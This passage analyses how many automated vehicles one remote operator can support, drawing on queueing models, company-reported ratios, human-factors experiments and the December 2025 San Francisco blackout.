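Rare, long cases can lengthen waits even when the average handling time does not change. Suppose one request in a hundred is a collision that occupies the operator for half an hour, while the others take 42 seconds each. The average handling time is still one minute, so the single operator's utilisation stays at 67 per cent, but the standard formula for mixed handling times gives an average wait of more than 9 minutes, up from 2. Waymo has a separate Event Response Team, which should keep such cases from delaying short questions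 about traffic cones, but a shuttle service with one person on duty has no such team.

### What harder streets do to the ratio

Difficult surroundings can increase both how often vehicles request help and how long each request takes. The table shows how many vehicles one operator can then serve at the same 67 per cent utilisation, under the simple queueing assumptions.

| Requests per vehicle per hour | Minutes per request | Fan-out | Vehicles for one operator | Average wait |
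|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60 | 40 | 2 min |
| 2 | 1 | 30 | 20 | 2 min |
| 1 | 2 | 30 | 20 | 4 min |
| 2 | 2 | 15 | 10 | 4 min |

Doubling the length of requests is worse than doubling their frequency. Either change halves the number of vehicles per operator, but longer requests also double the wait, because each vehicle queues behind longer conversations. If both double, as in the last row, the company would have to cut the ratio from 40 vehicles per operator to 7 to bring the wait back to two minutes.

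A company that moves its vehicles from a quiet suburb to a city centre can assign fewer vehicles to each operator, or improve the software until the vehicles send fewer requests for help. According to its letter, Zoox also monitors the utilisation of its remote staff in real time. If utilisation gets too high, the company can call in more people, pass work to another centre or make fewer robotaxis available to passengers.

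### A staffing model for a whole country

*Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2020) applies the same theory on a far larger scale. Goodall, a researcher at the Virginia Transportation Research Council, asked how many remote operators the United States would need if every vehicle drove itself. He used the Erlang C formula, a standard tool for call centres, which gives the probability that every operator is busy when a new request arrives.

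The model requires a request rate as an input, and no company had published one. Goodall instead used the rate of disengagements, which companies must report to California. A disengagement occurs when a test vehicle's automation fails or the test driver has to take over. Waymo's 2018 rate was equivalent to one disengagement every 397 hours at average American driving speeds. Goodall tried handling times of one, five and ten minutes. He also set a strict standard for availability, under which the chance that a vehicle needs help when no operator is free should be no greater than the chance that a human driver falls ill at the wheel. He estimated the chance of illness from the medical records of airline pilots.

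At Waymo's 2018 rate, the whole country would need between 4,074 and 37,538 operators, depending on the handling time. At one request per vehicle per hour, it would need between 1.4 million and 14.4 million. The standard of availability mattered little. In one case Goodall tested, tightening the permitted failure rate from one in a hundred per hour to one in a billion per hour required only 6.3 per cent more operators.

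The size of the pool explains this. When each vehicle makes one request an hour and each request takes one minute, Goodall's total is about 1 per cent above the minimum, at which every operator would be busy all the time. The workable ratio in a pool of hundreds of thousands of operators is therefore very close to the fan-out of 60. The lone operator in the earlier example was already struggling at 40. Real services fall between these extremes, and most are much closer to the lone operator.

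The request rate is the formula's weak point. Goodall acknowledged that a disengagement differs from a request for help and that future vehicles might request help more often than the reports indicate. The formula also assumes that vehicles request help independently of one another, which is untrue when a power cut stops many of them at once.

### The ratios that companies publish

In February 2026, after questions from the Senate, Waymo reported that about 70 agents, including its Event Response Team, are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. Roughly half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest work in two cities in the Philippines. Waymo still treats its operator-to-vehicle ratios as confidential, so outsiders calculated the commonly cited figure of 43 vehicles per operator by dividing the fleet size by the number of agents on duty.

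Chinese companies have given investors their ratios. WeRide (2026) held its 2025 results call on 23 March. Drawing on a newsletter's account of the call, the Swedish electronics magazine Elektroniktidningen (2026) reported that WeRide had 40 vehicles per remote operator in 2025, up from 10 a year earlier. It put Pony.ai's figure at 20. MarketBeat's *WeRide Q4 Earnings Call Highlights* also gives 40 for WeRide and lists it among the company's results in China, and KrASIA reports a fourfold improvement.

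| Service | Vehicles per operator | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, United States, February 2026 | About 43 | Whole fleet divided by agents on duty; help on request | Calculated from Waymo |
| WeRide, China, 2025 | 40 | Company's ratio for remote assistance | Elektroniktidningen, MarketBeat |
| Pony.ai, March 2026 | 20 | Company's ratio for its robotaxis | Elektroniktidningen |
| WeRide, Saudi Arabia, March 2026 | 3 | One operator for three vehicles | Elektroniktidningen |

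The two WeRide figures are the most useful pair in the table because they come from one company with broadly the same technology, yet they differ by a factor of 13. In Saudi Arabia, new streets may lead to more requests for help, or local authorities may want closer supervision. The service there may also be too small for a higher ratio, since a company with three cars in a city still has to put one person on duty. A ratio of 3 is therefore poor evidence that the cars drive badly.

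### Why nobody can rank them

Counting parked vehicles raises the number of vehicles per operator. Waymo's cars drive over 4 million miles a week, which is about 38,000 kilometres in an average hour. Goodall gives average speeds of 22 kilometres per hour on San Francisco's main streets and 45 for American driving as a whole. At those speeds, between about 850 and 1,740 Waymo cars would be moving in an average hour, or between 12 and 25 for each agent on duty. The rest of Waymo's 3,000 cars are charging, being cleaned, under repair or waiting for a passenger. A company that counted only its active vehicles would report a ratio perhaps half of Waymo's 43 for the same work.

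The count of operators is just as ambiguous, because it can mean the people on duty or everyone employed. Aurora's shift pattern averages 42 hours a week, so staffing one desk day and night takes four employees. If Waymo used that pattern, its 70 agents on duty would mean 280 on the payroll, and the ratio would fall from 43 vehicles per operator to about 11. WeRide's rise from 10 to 40 is also a factor of four, so it shows a large improvement only if the company counted its operators the same way in both years. The number on duty can also overstate the number at their desks. May Mobility's remote staff spend 80 minutes of each shift on breaks, so they are at their desks for about 84 per cent of it.

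Companies also divide the work differently. Waymo's count of 70 includes the Event Response Team, but not the roadside crews who fetch a stranded car. Another company might not count the people who talk to passengers, or might have the same operator do everything.

The largest unknown is how often vehicles request help, which the companies withhold. A high ratio normally suggests capable software, but a company can also achieve one with vehicles that request help too rarely, like the Eiheiji cart that hit a bicycle. Waymo's early requests take up agents' time, so a less cautious car would have a higher ratio in the table.

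Waymo's figures give an upper limit on how much agent time remote assistance takes. Seventy agents have 4,200 minutes between them each hour, and the service provides about 2,400 rides in that time, so assistance cannot take more than about 1 minute 45 seconds per ride on average. The average must be a good deal lower if agents are usually free when requests arrive, as Waymo's statement that they answer within seconds suggests.

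At Goodall's rate of one request every 397 hours, and with each request taking ten minutes, all of Waymo's moving cars together would keep less than one agent busy, but the company has 70 on duty. Some of those agents are held in reserve, and some requests are trivial, but remote work at Waymo is clearly much more common than the disengagement reports implied.

Elektroniktidningen acknowledges that Waymo and WeRide work in different places and that their services differ in many details, yet it treats the number of vehicles per operator as a measure of how mature the technology is. That is reasonable for one company in one city over several years, if the counting method stays the same. When comparing different companies, the ratio mostly measures cost. The newsletter behind the magazine's report discussed the ratio because more vehicles per operator means lower running costs, and WeRide lost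 231 million dollars in 2025.

An outsider judging the operators' work would need to know how many requests there are per hour of driving, how long each one waits for an operator and how long it takes to handle. The companies already have much of this data. Waymo records requests by city and time of day and measures how long its agents take to handle them, and Motional measures how long its staff take to connect to a vehicle and resolve the problem. A legal cap on the number of vehicles per operator would also need common definitions, because companies could otherwise meet it by changing what they count.

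### A German model of ten shuttles

The table of harder streets is based on an operator who works at the same speed all day. In *The work organization in teleoperated driving* (2024), Grabbe, Brettschneider and Bengler of the Technical University of Munich tried to include the effects of boredom and overload on operators, and the effects of stopped vehicles on the traffic around them. They used the functional resonance analysis method, which the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel developed to study complicated workplaces.

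The method describes a system as a set of activities, such as "drive", "monitor remotely" and "assist remotely", and traces how each depends on the others. One activity's output may serve as another's input, resource, precondition or time limit. Small, ordinary variations in several activities can then reinforce each other until something goes wrong, which Hollnagel calls functional resonance. For example, a slightly late answer matters little on an empty street but can start a queue when two other shuttles are already waiting.

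Grabbe and colleagues built a large descriptive model from 77 publications and interviews with seven specialists, and then a smaller one that they could run on a computer. In the smaller model, each shuttle travels 20 kilometres through city traffic, which takes an hour if the shuttle needs no help. One operator covers one, five or ten shuttles. Each shuttle needs assistance two, four or six times an hour, and remote driving far less often. In half of the cases, a dispatcher monitors the shuttles and passes requests to the operator, who only assists and drives.

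The operator's workload starts at 50 per cent. Assisting a shuttle adds 5 points and driving one adds 15, while each quiet minute subtracts 2 points, or 4 if there is a dispatcher. The operator is bored below 30 per cent and overloaded above 70 per cent, and requests take longer in both states. A stopped shuttle also slows the surrounding traffic, which lengthens the other shuttles' journeys and so gives them more time in which they might need help.

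The three variables make 18 combinations. Grabbe and colleagues excluded two as hopeless and ran the other 16 a thousand times each. In only three did the average workload stay between 30 and 70 per cent for the whole hour:

- five shuttles with few requests and no dispatcher
- five shuttles with a medium number of requests and a dispatcher
- ten shuttles with few requests and a dispatcher

An operator with a single shuttle was bored in every case. Grabbe and colleagues conclude that one person can manage ten vehicles if requests are rare and a dispatcher shares the work. Two companies in the field, Ottopia and Einride, had already proposed the same number.

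The conclusion looks weaker once the dispatcher is counted. Ten shuttles with one operator and one dispatcher is five shuttles per person, the same as in the first workable case. With a medium number of requests, the ratio is two and a half. Both ratios would be higher if one dispatcher could serve several operators, but the model does not include this.

Utilisation also casts doubt on the case with ten shuttles. Each hour, they produce about 20 requests for assistance and 5 for remote driving. At the model's fastest handling times, two and three minutes respectively, these requests take 55 minutes, a utilisation of 92 per cent. The real figure would be somewhat lower, because a stopped shuttle sends no new requests and part of each handling time is the shuttle's own minimal risk manoeuvre. But a workload score that needs quiet minutes to recover still seems unlikely to stay comfortable.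 The model's other results support this doubt. Traffic flow remained adequate in all three workable cases, but by the time the last shuttle arrived, the scores for punctuality, passenger satisfaction and safety had all fallen into the critical range, largely because of queues.

Grabbe and colleagues reason about the effect of the operational design domain (ODD) but do not measure it. They argue that a wider ODD makes the ADS less reliable and so produces more requests. They also argue that a company has to know how much conditions vary within the ODD, since a storm can affect many vehicles at once. The simulation represents these effects only through its three request rates, which came from the interviews because no data were available.

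Grabbe and colleagues write that the choice of ODD, the organisation of the work and the type of task are fundamental, while training, screens and network delay are "fine-tuning". This may well be right, and it agrees with Andersson and Söderman's account. But the simulation cannot support it, because it assumed a well-designed workstation, a perfect connection and a trained operator who makes no mistakes, so it could not show how much these factors matter when they vary.

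The workload points are the least certain part. The seven people interviewed knew remote operation mainly as designers, and the model includes the assumption that a second request takes an operator the same effort as the first, however many vehicles are already on the screen.

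## Dividing attention among several vehicles

Experiments suggest that an operator who helps one vehicle while answering for others works more slowly or less accurately. Grabbe and colleagues' assumption about the second request keeps their simulation simple but conflicts with this finding. The size of the loss depends on whether the operator has to watch the other vehicles or only answer them, and on how much the software does in each case.

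### What each extra vehicle adds

An operator watching six video feeds has to look at the right one to notice that a car has stopped behind a delivery van. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (Schrank, Walocha and colleagues, 2023) uses a model in which four things affect where a person looks: how much something stands out, how much effort it takes to look there, how likely the person thinks it is that something will happen there, and how much it matters. A red border makes a feed stand out, and a feed on the far side of the desk takes more effort to check. Operators look less often at a car that has driven perfectly all morning, which is reasonable but means they may miss its first mistake.

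An operator can look at a vehicle without noticing that something has changed. In a one-second glance, a car waiting at a red light can look the same as one stuck at a green light unless the operator notices the light.

The operator then has to remember the state of each vehicle. While guiding the first car around the van, they may need to remember that a passenger with a pram is boarding the second and that the fifth is entering an area with a weak network. When the first car drives off, they return to the other pictures, which have all changed. Working out where the traffic is in a single scene can take 7 seconds or more, so an operator who has been away for a minute cannot catch up on five scenes at once.

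Choosing where to look and noticing changes get harder with every added vehicle, even when none of them needs help. Remembering information and switching attention become difficult mainly when the operator has to help a vehicle. Most earlier studies tested watching and helping together, so their results depended on how long and complicated the help was. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), by Bogg and Birrell, gives this as the main reason estimates of how many vehicles or robots one person can supervise range from two to twelve.

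### Watching three to nine vehicles in Coventry

Bogg and Birrell had 24 people watch simulated automated vehicles in a suburban area modelled on Coventry. When a vehicle seemed to need help, participants assigned it to a separate, fictitious remote operator rather than helping it themselves. The participants were experienced drivers with little experience of monitoring, according to Coventry University's press summary, *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025).

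In the experiment that Bogg and Birrell (2026) describe in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, each participant completed four 15-minute trials, one each with three, five, seven and nine vehicles. A 50-inch screen showed a forward video from each vehicle, along with a coloured border, a stopwatch that ran while the vehicle was stationary, and a text message giving the reason for the stop. Stops lasted about 20 seconds on average, and many, such as those at traffic lights, needed no action.

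About once every ten minutes, each vehicle made a longer stop, lasting 51 seconds on average, that Bogg and Birrell had designed to prompt an intervention. The vehicle either requested help, failed to move when the light turned green, stood blocked at a junction, or stopped without giving a reason.

Participants had the highest situation awareness with five vehicles and monitored best with five to seven. They took an average of 13 seconds to respond. With only three vehicles, they tended to micromanage, mistaking ordinary stops for problems and calling for unnecessary interventions.

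The two accounts differ on how well people performed with nine vehicles. According to the paper, people could manage temporary surges of up to nine without a significant loss of performance, but the university's summary says that performance "dropped considerably". With only 24 participants, a real drop may not be statistically significant, which might explain the difference, but it would be unwise to plan a service around nine vehicles. The study also did not test surges, because the number of vehicles stayed the same throughout each trial. The result shows at most that people can watch nine vehicles for a quarter of an hour.

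The figure of five to seven has other limits. The vehicles were recordings, so participants could not affect what happened and never had to assist or drive. The pictures also became smaller as the number of vehicles rose, which may explain part of the difficulty with nine. A company could fix that with more screens. Fifteen minutes is also much shorter than a 12-hour shift.

The most important limitation is how much the vehicles reported about themselves. Participants called for an intervention 92 per cent of the time when a vehicle's message requested one, and held back 94 per cent of the time when it did not. They were mostly acting on the vehicles' own assessments, and all the problems they had to find involved a vehicle that had stopped. The Eiheiji cart that hit a parked bicycle was still moving and apparently sent no message beforehand. Catching that kind of mistake by eye is much harder,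 and even five vehicles may be too many for an operator to monitor in this way.

### Why seven and forty can both be right

These numbers are far lower than the ratios of about 40 vehicles per operator at Waymo and WeRide, where operators answer requests and so do not have to search for vehicles that need help.

In the Coventry study, each vehicle presented a designed problem about every ten minutes, so a participant with seven vehicles faced one about every 86 seconds. An operator who receives one request an hour from each of 40 vehicles would make decisions about as often, once every 90 seconds on average. But the Coventry participant also had to keep checking seven videos between decisions.

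The rate of problems also matters, but Bogg and Birrell did not vary it. If each vehicle had needed attention once an hour, people might have managed more than seven, or they might have grown bored and missed the few problems that occurred. Five to seven vehicles is therefore a reasonable starting point, not a legal or biological maximum, for staff who watch problems develop slowly on streets where the vehicles stop often and report the reason. The range gives little guidance for a service whose staff respond only to requests.

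### What a missing alert did

The coloured border in the Coventry display normally turned amber once a vehicle had been stationary for ten seconds. To test whether this alert helped, Bogg and Birrell switched it off for the last stop of one vehicle in each trial, so each participant saw four long stops without it. Across all participants, half of these stops were designed to prompt an intervention and half were harmless.

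Participants intervened more often without the alert, whether or not the vehicle seemed to need help, although Bogg and Birrell had expected them to miss more problems. The alert thus reduced unnecessary interventions but also some that an operator might want, which is why Bogg and Birrell call it a "double-edged sword".

They attribute the result to a dislike of leaving tasks unfinished and a preference for acting over waiting. On this account, an amber border reassures the operator that the software has registered the delay. But the participants had learned during the session that the border turns amber after ten seconds, so when it didn't, they could reasonably have concluded that the software was broken. Telling these explanations apart would require a group that never had an alert. The test stops also always came last, so participants may have behaved differently because the trial was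 nearly over.

A stopwatch ran in every trial, so the experiment did not test its effect. Participants said they found it useful, but it may also have encouraged them to intervene. The longer a vehicle stood still, the more likely they were to do so (correlation 0.83).

Of the unnecessary interventions, 53.7 per cent happened while passengers were getting on or off, 22.4 per cent at traffic lights and 17.4 per cent in congestion. Passenger stops lasted 45 seconds on average, and participants could not see whether anyone was still boarding. One participant explained that a deliberate stop began to look like a fault as time passed without news.

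This matters especially for shuttles and buses, which stop for passengers all day. Participants suggested a camera inside the vehicle or messages about the passengers' progress. Either would probably help a bus service more than changing the timing of the alert, since it would give the operator the missing information. However, participants in the Coventry study found too many messages distracting.

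### Too little work

The needless interventions by operators with three vehicles are the most direct evidence that a light workload can make a remote operator's decisions worse. Each one takes up a colleague's time, delays vehicles that need help and may stop a journey that was going well, even though a company might accept it as harmless caution.

Staff at Eiheiji also oversee up to three vehicles, but after hours in which nothing goes wrong, they are more likely to miss something than to interfere too much. In the Coventry trials, three vehicles produced a designed problem about every three minutes, whereas an Eiheiji operator may go a whole season without an emergency. The trials show what people do when they have attention to spare, but not what they do after hours without a problem. In classic experiments on vigilance, people watching for rare signals begin to miss more of them within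 about half an hour, twice the length of a Coventry trial.

Quiet periods also tempt people to do something else. Schrank and colleagues illustrate the danger of distraction with the case of a railway controller in Bavaria who was playing a game on his phone when two trains collided on a single track, killing twelve people, though they do not say that he was bored.

An obvious remedy for boredom is to give the operator more vehicles, if the company has them. A service with only three carts has to find the operator other work, which is risky if that work competes with an urgent request, as the side task did in the study of train operators. The safest choice seems to be work that the operator can drop at once without having to remember anything.

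### Up to four requests at the same moment

In ROADS, an experiment with motorway road works, Colley and colleagues also tested what happens when several vehicles need help at once. The 23 participants chose among suggested paths, placed waypoints or drew a path with the mouse. Each participant used all three methods with one, two, three and four vehicles, for a total of 12 trials and 30 requests per person. All the requests in a trial arrived together, and the participant had two minutes to resolve them. Participants could open two vehicles at once but control only one, while the other stayed visible in a smaller picture.

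As operators handled more vehicles, they missed more requests, the vehicles spent more time waiting, and steering became less accurate. Colley and colleagues measured steering accuracy by adding up how far the vehicles strayed from the centre of a lane along the route. The table gives averages across the three methods, with workload on a 20-point scale.

| Requests at once | Reported workload | Departure from lane centre |
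|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 100 |
| 2 | 7.8 | 117 |
| 3 | 8.9 | 134 |
| 4 | 9.5 | 125 |

Both measures changed significantly, in the statistical sense, when the number of requests rose from one to two, so the second request affected how well people handled the first. The slight improvement in accuracy from three requests to four is probably due to chance.

Workload and usability differed greatly between control methods. Workload was 6.1 for choosing a path, 8.0 for setting waypoints and 9.7 for drawing. Usability scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, were 82, 65 and 58 respectively. Drawing became especially difficult with four vehicles, partly because four vehicles at the standard zoom need at least 12 choices or 40 drawings in two minutes, which leaves at most ten seconds for each choice and three for each drawing.

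A company that wants its operators to handle overlapping requests would therefore gain more from improving the vehicles' suggestions than from seeking faster operators. However, the experiment favored suggested paths because at least one was always correct. When a real system offers three bad paths, the operator needs to set waypoints or override the suggestions in another way, and may have to work out why they are wrong while other vehicles wait.

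Colley and colleagues write that participants were more satisfied with two requests than with one, and they use this to narrow the ideal number to two. Their own figures contradict this, because the score for two requests was higher, and lower scores mean greater satisfaction on the scale as they present it. The other evidence supports the more modest conclusion that young, rested people can handle two or three simple requests at a time, but do each less well than they would a single request.

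Eye tracking showed that, with two or more requests, participants spent over 60 per cent of their time looking at the vehicle they were controlling, about 30 per cent looking at the second vehicle and only a few per cent looking at the list of requests. This did no harm in the experiment because no new requests appeared. In a control centre, new urgent requests would appear on the list, so they would need a sound or another signal that the operator cannot overlook. One participant proposed that the main picture switch automatically to the most urgent vehicle after a short warning. Operators would not have to search for that vehicle, but the switch could interrupt them halfway through instructing another.

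### One request and a number to remember

Schrank and colleagues measured the effect of a second task more precisely, though without a second vehicle. They built a workplace with six ordinary monitors and a touchscreen and recruited people with the engineering qualifications that German law requires of remote operators. Technical problems spoiled the data of seven participants, leaving 34, aged 23 to 31.

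Participants answered requests from a simulated shuttle in three situations. In the first, the shuttle had stopped because of buildings reflected in a puddle, and the operator only had to give clearance. In the second, a parked vehicle blocked the lane, and the operator set waypoints around it through the oncoming lane. In the third, the road was closed and the operator picked another route.

Schrank and colleagues added a memory task to imitate the strain of parallel work. A voice read out a digit every five seconds, and the participant had to say whether it matched the previous digit or, in the harder version, the one before that. The table shows the range of average times across the three situations and the mean of the participants' own ratings.

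| Memory task | Time to accept the request | Time to resolve it | Situation awareness (−5 to 13) | Workload (1 to 21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4–7.6 s | 33–51 s | 7.6 | 6.5 |
| Previous digit | 6.2–6.3 s | 29–47 s | 7.1 | 8.7 |
| Digit before that | 5.9–6.2 s | 34–54 s | 6.0 | 10.3 |

Participants took about 7 seconds longer to resolve a request with the harder version of the memory task than with the easier one, and they felt less aware of the scene. The memory task did not slow them down in accepting a request, which takes one click and little thought.

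Oddly, participants were slightly faster with the easy memory task than with none. Practice is the most likely reason, because everyone began with the trials that had no memory task. Adding a second task therefore probably slows people more than the table suggests. The comparison between the two memory tasks is more reliable because Schrank and colleagues varied their order.

Spoken digits are also an imperfect substitute for a vehicle. They arrive steadily and leave the eyes free, whereas a second shuttle would need the operator's eyes as well. It might need nothing for ten minutes and then take up all of the operator's attention. Participants' own ratings of awareness are also a weak check on mistakes, because people cannot report missing something they did not notice.

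Schrank and colleagues' results support their cautious conclusions. They recommend that operators start with a few tasks and take on others slowly, with checks on safety and performance. They also recommend that someone else talk to the passengers, a duty that added to the operator's load in the Eiheiji drill.

### What the screen should show before recovery

An operator who turns to a stopped vehicle needs to know what its software has detected and why it has stopped. Demonstration projects in Japan have used two kinds of display for this. One shows in detail what the system recognises and how it judges it, and the other reduces this information to simple diagrams. *Analysis of Features of Information Presentation in Remote Monitoring Systems* (Yasui, Otsu and Izumi, 2025) compared the two in simulated monitoring and recovery tasks.

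The detailed display drew attention to objects that people usually overlook, but it could become annoying in heavy traffic. Operators had difficulty noticing some objects with the diagrams, but a diagram that contained the right information guided their attention and could shorten the recovery.

The diagram seems better suited to an operator with several vehicles, who has to understand each stop quickly. However, the software determines what the diagram shows, which is a serious weakness. If the software mistakes exhaust smoke for a solid object, the diagram will show a solid object. The operator therefore needs the plain video beside the diagram and a way to call up the details when the two do not match.

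Kuribayashi, Takeuchi and colleagues (2023) found that showing operators what the automated driving system had recognised could divide their attention and impair their performance when they intervened. Their results suggest that it helps to display this information at the point on the touchscreen where the operator has to act, so that the operator does not have to look back and forth.

It is also unclear how many screens operators need. Colley and colleagues point out that people who tried an earlier version of the German workplace, with almost the same layout, said one monitor would be enough. In another project they describe, HAVOC, 15 people monitored ten automated trucks and helped in five events, using a steering wheel and pedals in two of them. These participants complained of having too little information. They wanted a view all around the truck and could not tell when it was ready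 to drive itself again. Operators need much more information when they start to drive, so a display that works for monitoring ten trucks will not work for driving one that needs help.

### Who covers the other vehicles?

When an operator overseeing ten trucks concentrates on one, someone or something has to be responsible for the other nine. Colley and colleagues quote Hashimoto and colleagues, who posed a version of this problem for automated carts in Japan. They asked how many additional operators the other N−1 carts need when one person looking after N carts has to take over one of them. They also asked how large N can be, how hard it is to grasp the situation of several vehicles in an emergency, and what is lost in switching between them.

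How serious the problem is depends largely on how long one vehicle occupies the operator. Suppose ten vehicles each need help once an hour, at unrelated times. The chance that another vehicle will need help is about 14 per cent during a one-minute request and about 78 per cent during ten minutes of remote driving. A service therefore needs a plan for the remaining vehicles whenever an operator drives, but it can often do without special arrangements if its operators only answer short questions.

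How an operator divides attention also depends on whether the vehicles need watching at all. Schrank and colleagues explain that in Germany the operator becomes involved only when a vehicle has detected a problem and sent a request, and the law does not allow the intervention to be time-critical. Vehicles that meet this standard can drive on while the operator is busy and, if necessary, stop and wait. In a large shared pool of agents like Waymo's, another agent takes the next request. Hashimoto's question is hardest for small services and for those that rely on a person to notice trouble.

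**Separate monitors and interveners.** One person watches the vehicles and another helps when needed, as was assumed in the Coventry experiment, so the monitor doesn't have to look away from the other vehicles. Colley and colleagues summarise a proposal by Schrank and a colleague to divide the work further in German public transport. A coordinator keeps an overview of all incidents, driving operators control individual vehicles, system operators manage a fleet, and other staff support them.

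The main cost of continuous monitoring is the monitors' wages. If each monitor watches six vehicles, 42 vehicles need seven monitors. If each vehicle sends one request an hour and a request takes a minute, two interveners can comfortably handle the requests. That makes nine people, or fewer than five vehicles per person. Without the monitors, the two interveners would cover 21 vehicles each. Monitoring would have to prevent a lot of harm to justify the extra staff, and the Coventry result casts doubt on whether it would, because people there mostly followed the vehicles' own messages.

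Passing a case from one person to another also takes time. Participants in the Coventry experiment needed 13 seconds on average to decide that a vehicle needed help. If a second person then accepted the case and resolved it as quickly as the participants in the German workplace, even a simple clearance would take over 50 seconds, compared with about 40 if the vehicle sent its request directly to the second person. These times come from different experiments, so the total is only a rough estimate.

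When a monitor hands a vehicle over to an intervener, some of what the monitor knows is lost. At the exhibition centre in Birmingham, a monitor might have seen a marshal wave three cars to the left before the shuttle stopped. The intervener would open the video and see the marshal standing still, and would have no reason to rewind unless they suspected they had missed something. A short spoken or written reason from the monitor for the handover would help, much as a stated cause seems to help when a vehicle sends a request. In Coventry the second operator was imaginary, so nobody measured this loss.

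Handing a case to a second person also has a benefit, because that person looks at the scene afresh and may catch the monitor's mistake. This was not possible when a single agent answered the question about the Austin school bus. It works only if the intervener sees the video before hearing the monitor's opinion, which conflicts with the aim of passing on the reason quickly. The monitor should also keep watching the vehicle until the other person has formally accepted the case. In the German workplace, an "Accept" button moves the request into the operator's task list, which leaves little doubt about who has it.

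A second operator can be kept in reserve to step in when the first is busy. It usually makes more sense for the reserve to take the quiet vehicles, since the first operator already understands the difficult scene and would lose that understanding by handing it over. But if looking over each vehicle takes three seconds, as in the earlier example of continuous watching, the reserve needs 27 seconds to look over nine vehicles. By then, the first operator may almost have finished a simple request. A reserve is therefore worth calling for collisions and remote driving, but rarely for simple requests such as a question about traffic cones.

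A reserve operator who does nothing else is expensive and likely to be bored. Neighbouring operators can cover for each other instead. If two people watch five vehicles each and one has to drive a vehicle, the other can take over the remaining four and watch nine in total, the largest number tested in Coventry. If they start with seven each, the second person ends up with 13, and there is no evidence on how well people can watch that many. A company that relies on this arrangement should therefore staff for five vehicles per monitor, even though people watched seven equally well. It also needs a rule for when both operators are busy, and the arrangement cannot work in a control room with one person on duty.

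When a service has only one operator, it can keep the other vehicles stationary while that person deals with one of them. This avoids handing cases to someone else or paying extra wages. At Eiheiji, holding a cart at a stop is easy because it does not leave until the operator starts it. The passengers wait in a safe place and know where they are.

A ten-minute hold on nine vehicles already on the road causes 90 vehicle-minutes of delay, and in mixed traffic it leaves ten vehicles stationary instead of one. It would be better to let each of the nine continue to its next stop and wait there, provided its ADS can drive that far without anyone watching. If the ADS cannot be trusted to do so, the service should not have given one person ten vehicles.

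The pause also creates more work for the operator afterwards. They have to look at nine scenes that have changed and release the vehicles one at a time, while passengers in several of them ask what has happened. If each release takes half a minute, the last vehicle leaves four and a half minutes after the original problem is over. Automatic release would be faster, but it would only work for vehicles that stopped because the operator was busy and have no problem of their own.

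## When many vehicles ask for help at once

Correlated requests are requests for help that arrive together because one cause affects many vehicles. A plan for covering nine vehicles while an operator helps a tenth assumes that the nine won't need help during that time. They may need it if whatever stopped the tenth affects them too.

A single event can leave many vehicles needing help at once. A power cut turns off the traffic lights at every junction in a district, a storm can take every vehicle in a city outside its ODD within minutes, and a closed bridge stops one car after another at the same barrier. When the mobile network fails, vehicles may need help but be unable to request it. A whole fleet may run the same software version, so one fault can stop cars that are miles apart on clear roads, whereas hundreds of human drivers seldom make the same mistake at the same time.

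Many simultaneous requests can leave vehicles waiting while barely changing the daily averages. With Waymo's 3,000 vehicles and 70 agents, if each vehicle sends a one-minute request once an hour, an average of 50 agents are busy. As long as the requests are independent, fewer than one in a hundred has to wait. If 300 vehicles then each send one extra request at the same moment, only about 20 agents are free, so about 280 of those requests have to wait. The day's total rises only from 72,000 to 72,300, so average utilisation barely changes, and the ratio stays at 43 vehicles per agent.

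### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, about 130,000 homes and businesses according to Fortune. Waymo (2026) described what happened next in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi services in the state. Some traffic lights had gone out by noon. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but the ADS sometimes sends an agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go, then waits for the answer.

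Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble in the first hours of the outage. At about 3 p.m. the company began returning some of them to their depot because its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 p.m., around sunset, confirmation requests rose far above their usual level. Agents took longer to answer, and some cars waited at dark junctions for a response. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and told its cars to pull over and park so it could return them to the depots in waves. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

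Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a statement published three days after the blackout, reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. That is surprisingly few for the trouble they caused. If every crossing had needed a one-minute check and they had been spread evenly from noon to 11 p.m., the checks would have kept about 11 agents busy. If half the crossings had fallen in the hour before the suspension, the checks in that hour would have occupied about 58 agents, on top of those handling requests from other cities. Waymo has not published how many crossings led to a request or when those requests came.

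### Counting the stopped cars

Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo, citing trade secrets, declined to say how many vehicles had stalled when asked at a CPUC conference in January. Waymo released figures three weeks later. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area, and they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car could not proceed without outside help. In over 96 per cent of these cases, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it.

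A committee of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors held a hearing on the blackout on 2 March 2026. Robotaxis had stalled over 1,500 times during it, an average of about two stops per affected car. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reported this figure in its summary as the number of cars, but a Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that some cars stopped more than once.

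The 1,593 stops are also a poor measure of the agents' backlog, because they include cars held up in ordinary congestion and leave out every wait of less than two minutes. Since each stop lasted at least two minutes, together they lasted more than 53 hours, but Waymo would not tell the supervisors how long its vehicles had obstructed traffic.

At least three vehicles directly hindered emergency services, according to SFCTA. An ambulance lost 40 minutes, and robotaxis blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

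Waymo's customer support and its hotline for first responders were also backed up. Fortune (2025) reported that a passenger in a stopped car gave up on customer support after about three minutes because so many others were calling. The city's emergency dispatchers called the hotline 31 times, The Voice of San Francisco reported from the hearing. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). The mayor eventually called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to be taken off the road, according to his account in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Agents should deal first with cars that are blocking ambulances, but the dispatchers who knew about these cars could not get through to tell the agents.

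### Three hundred requests and seventy agents

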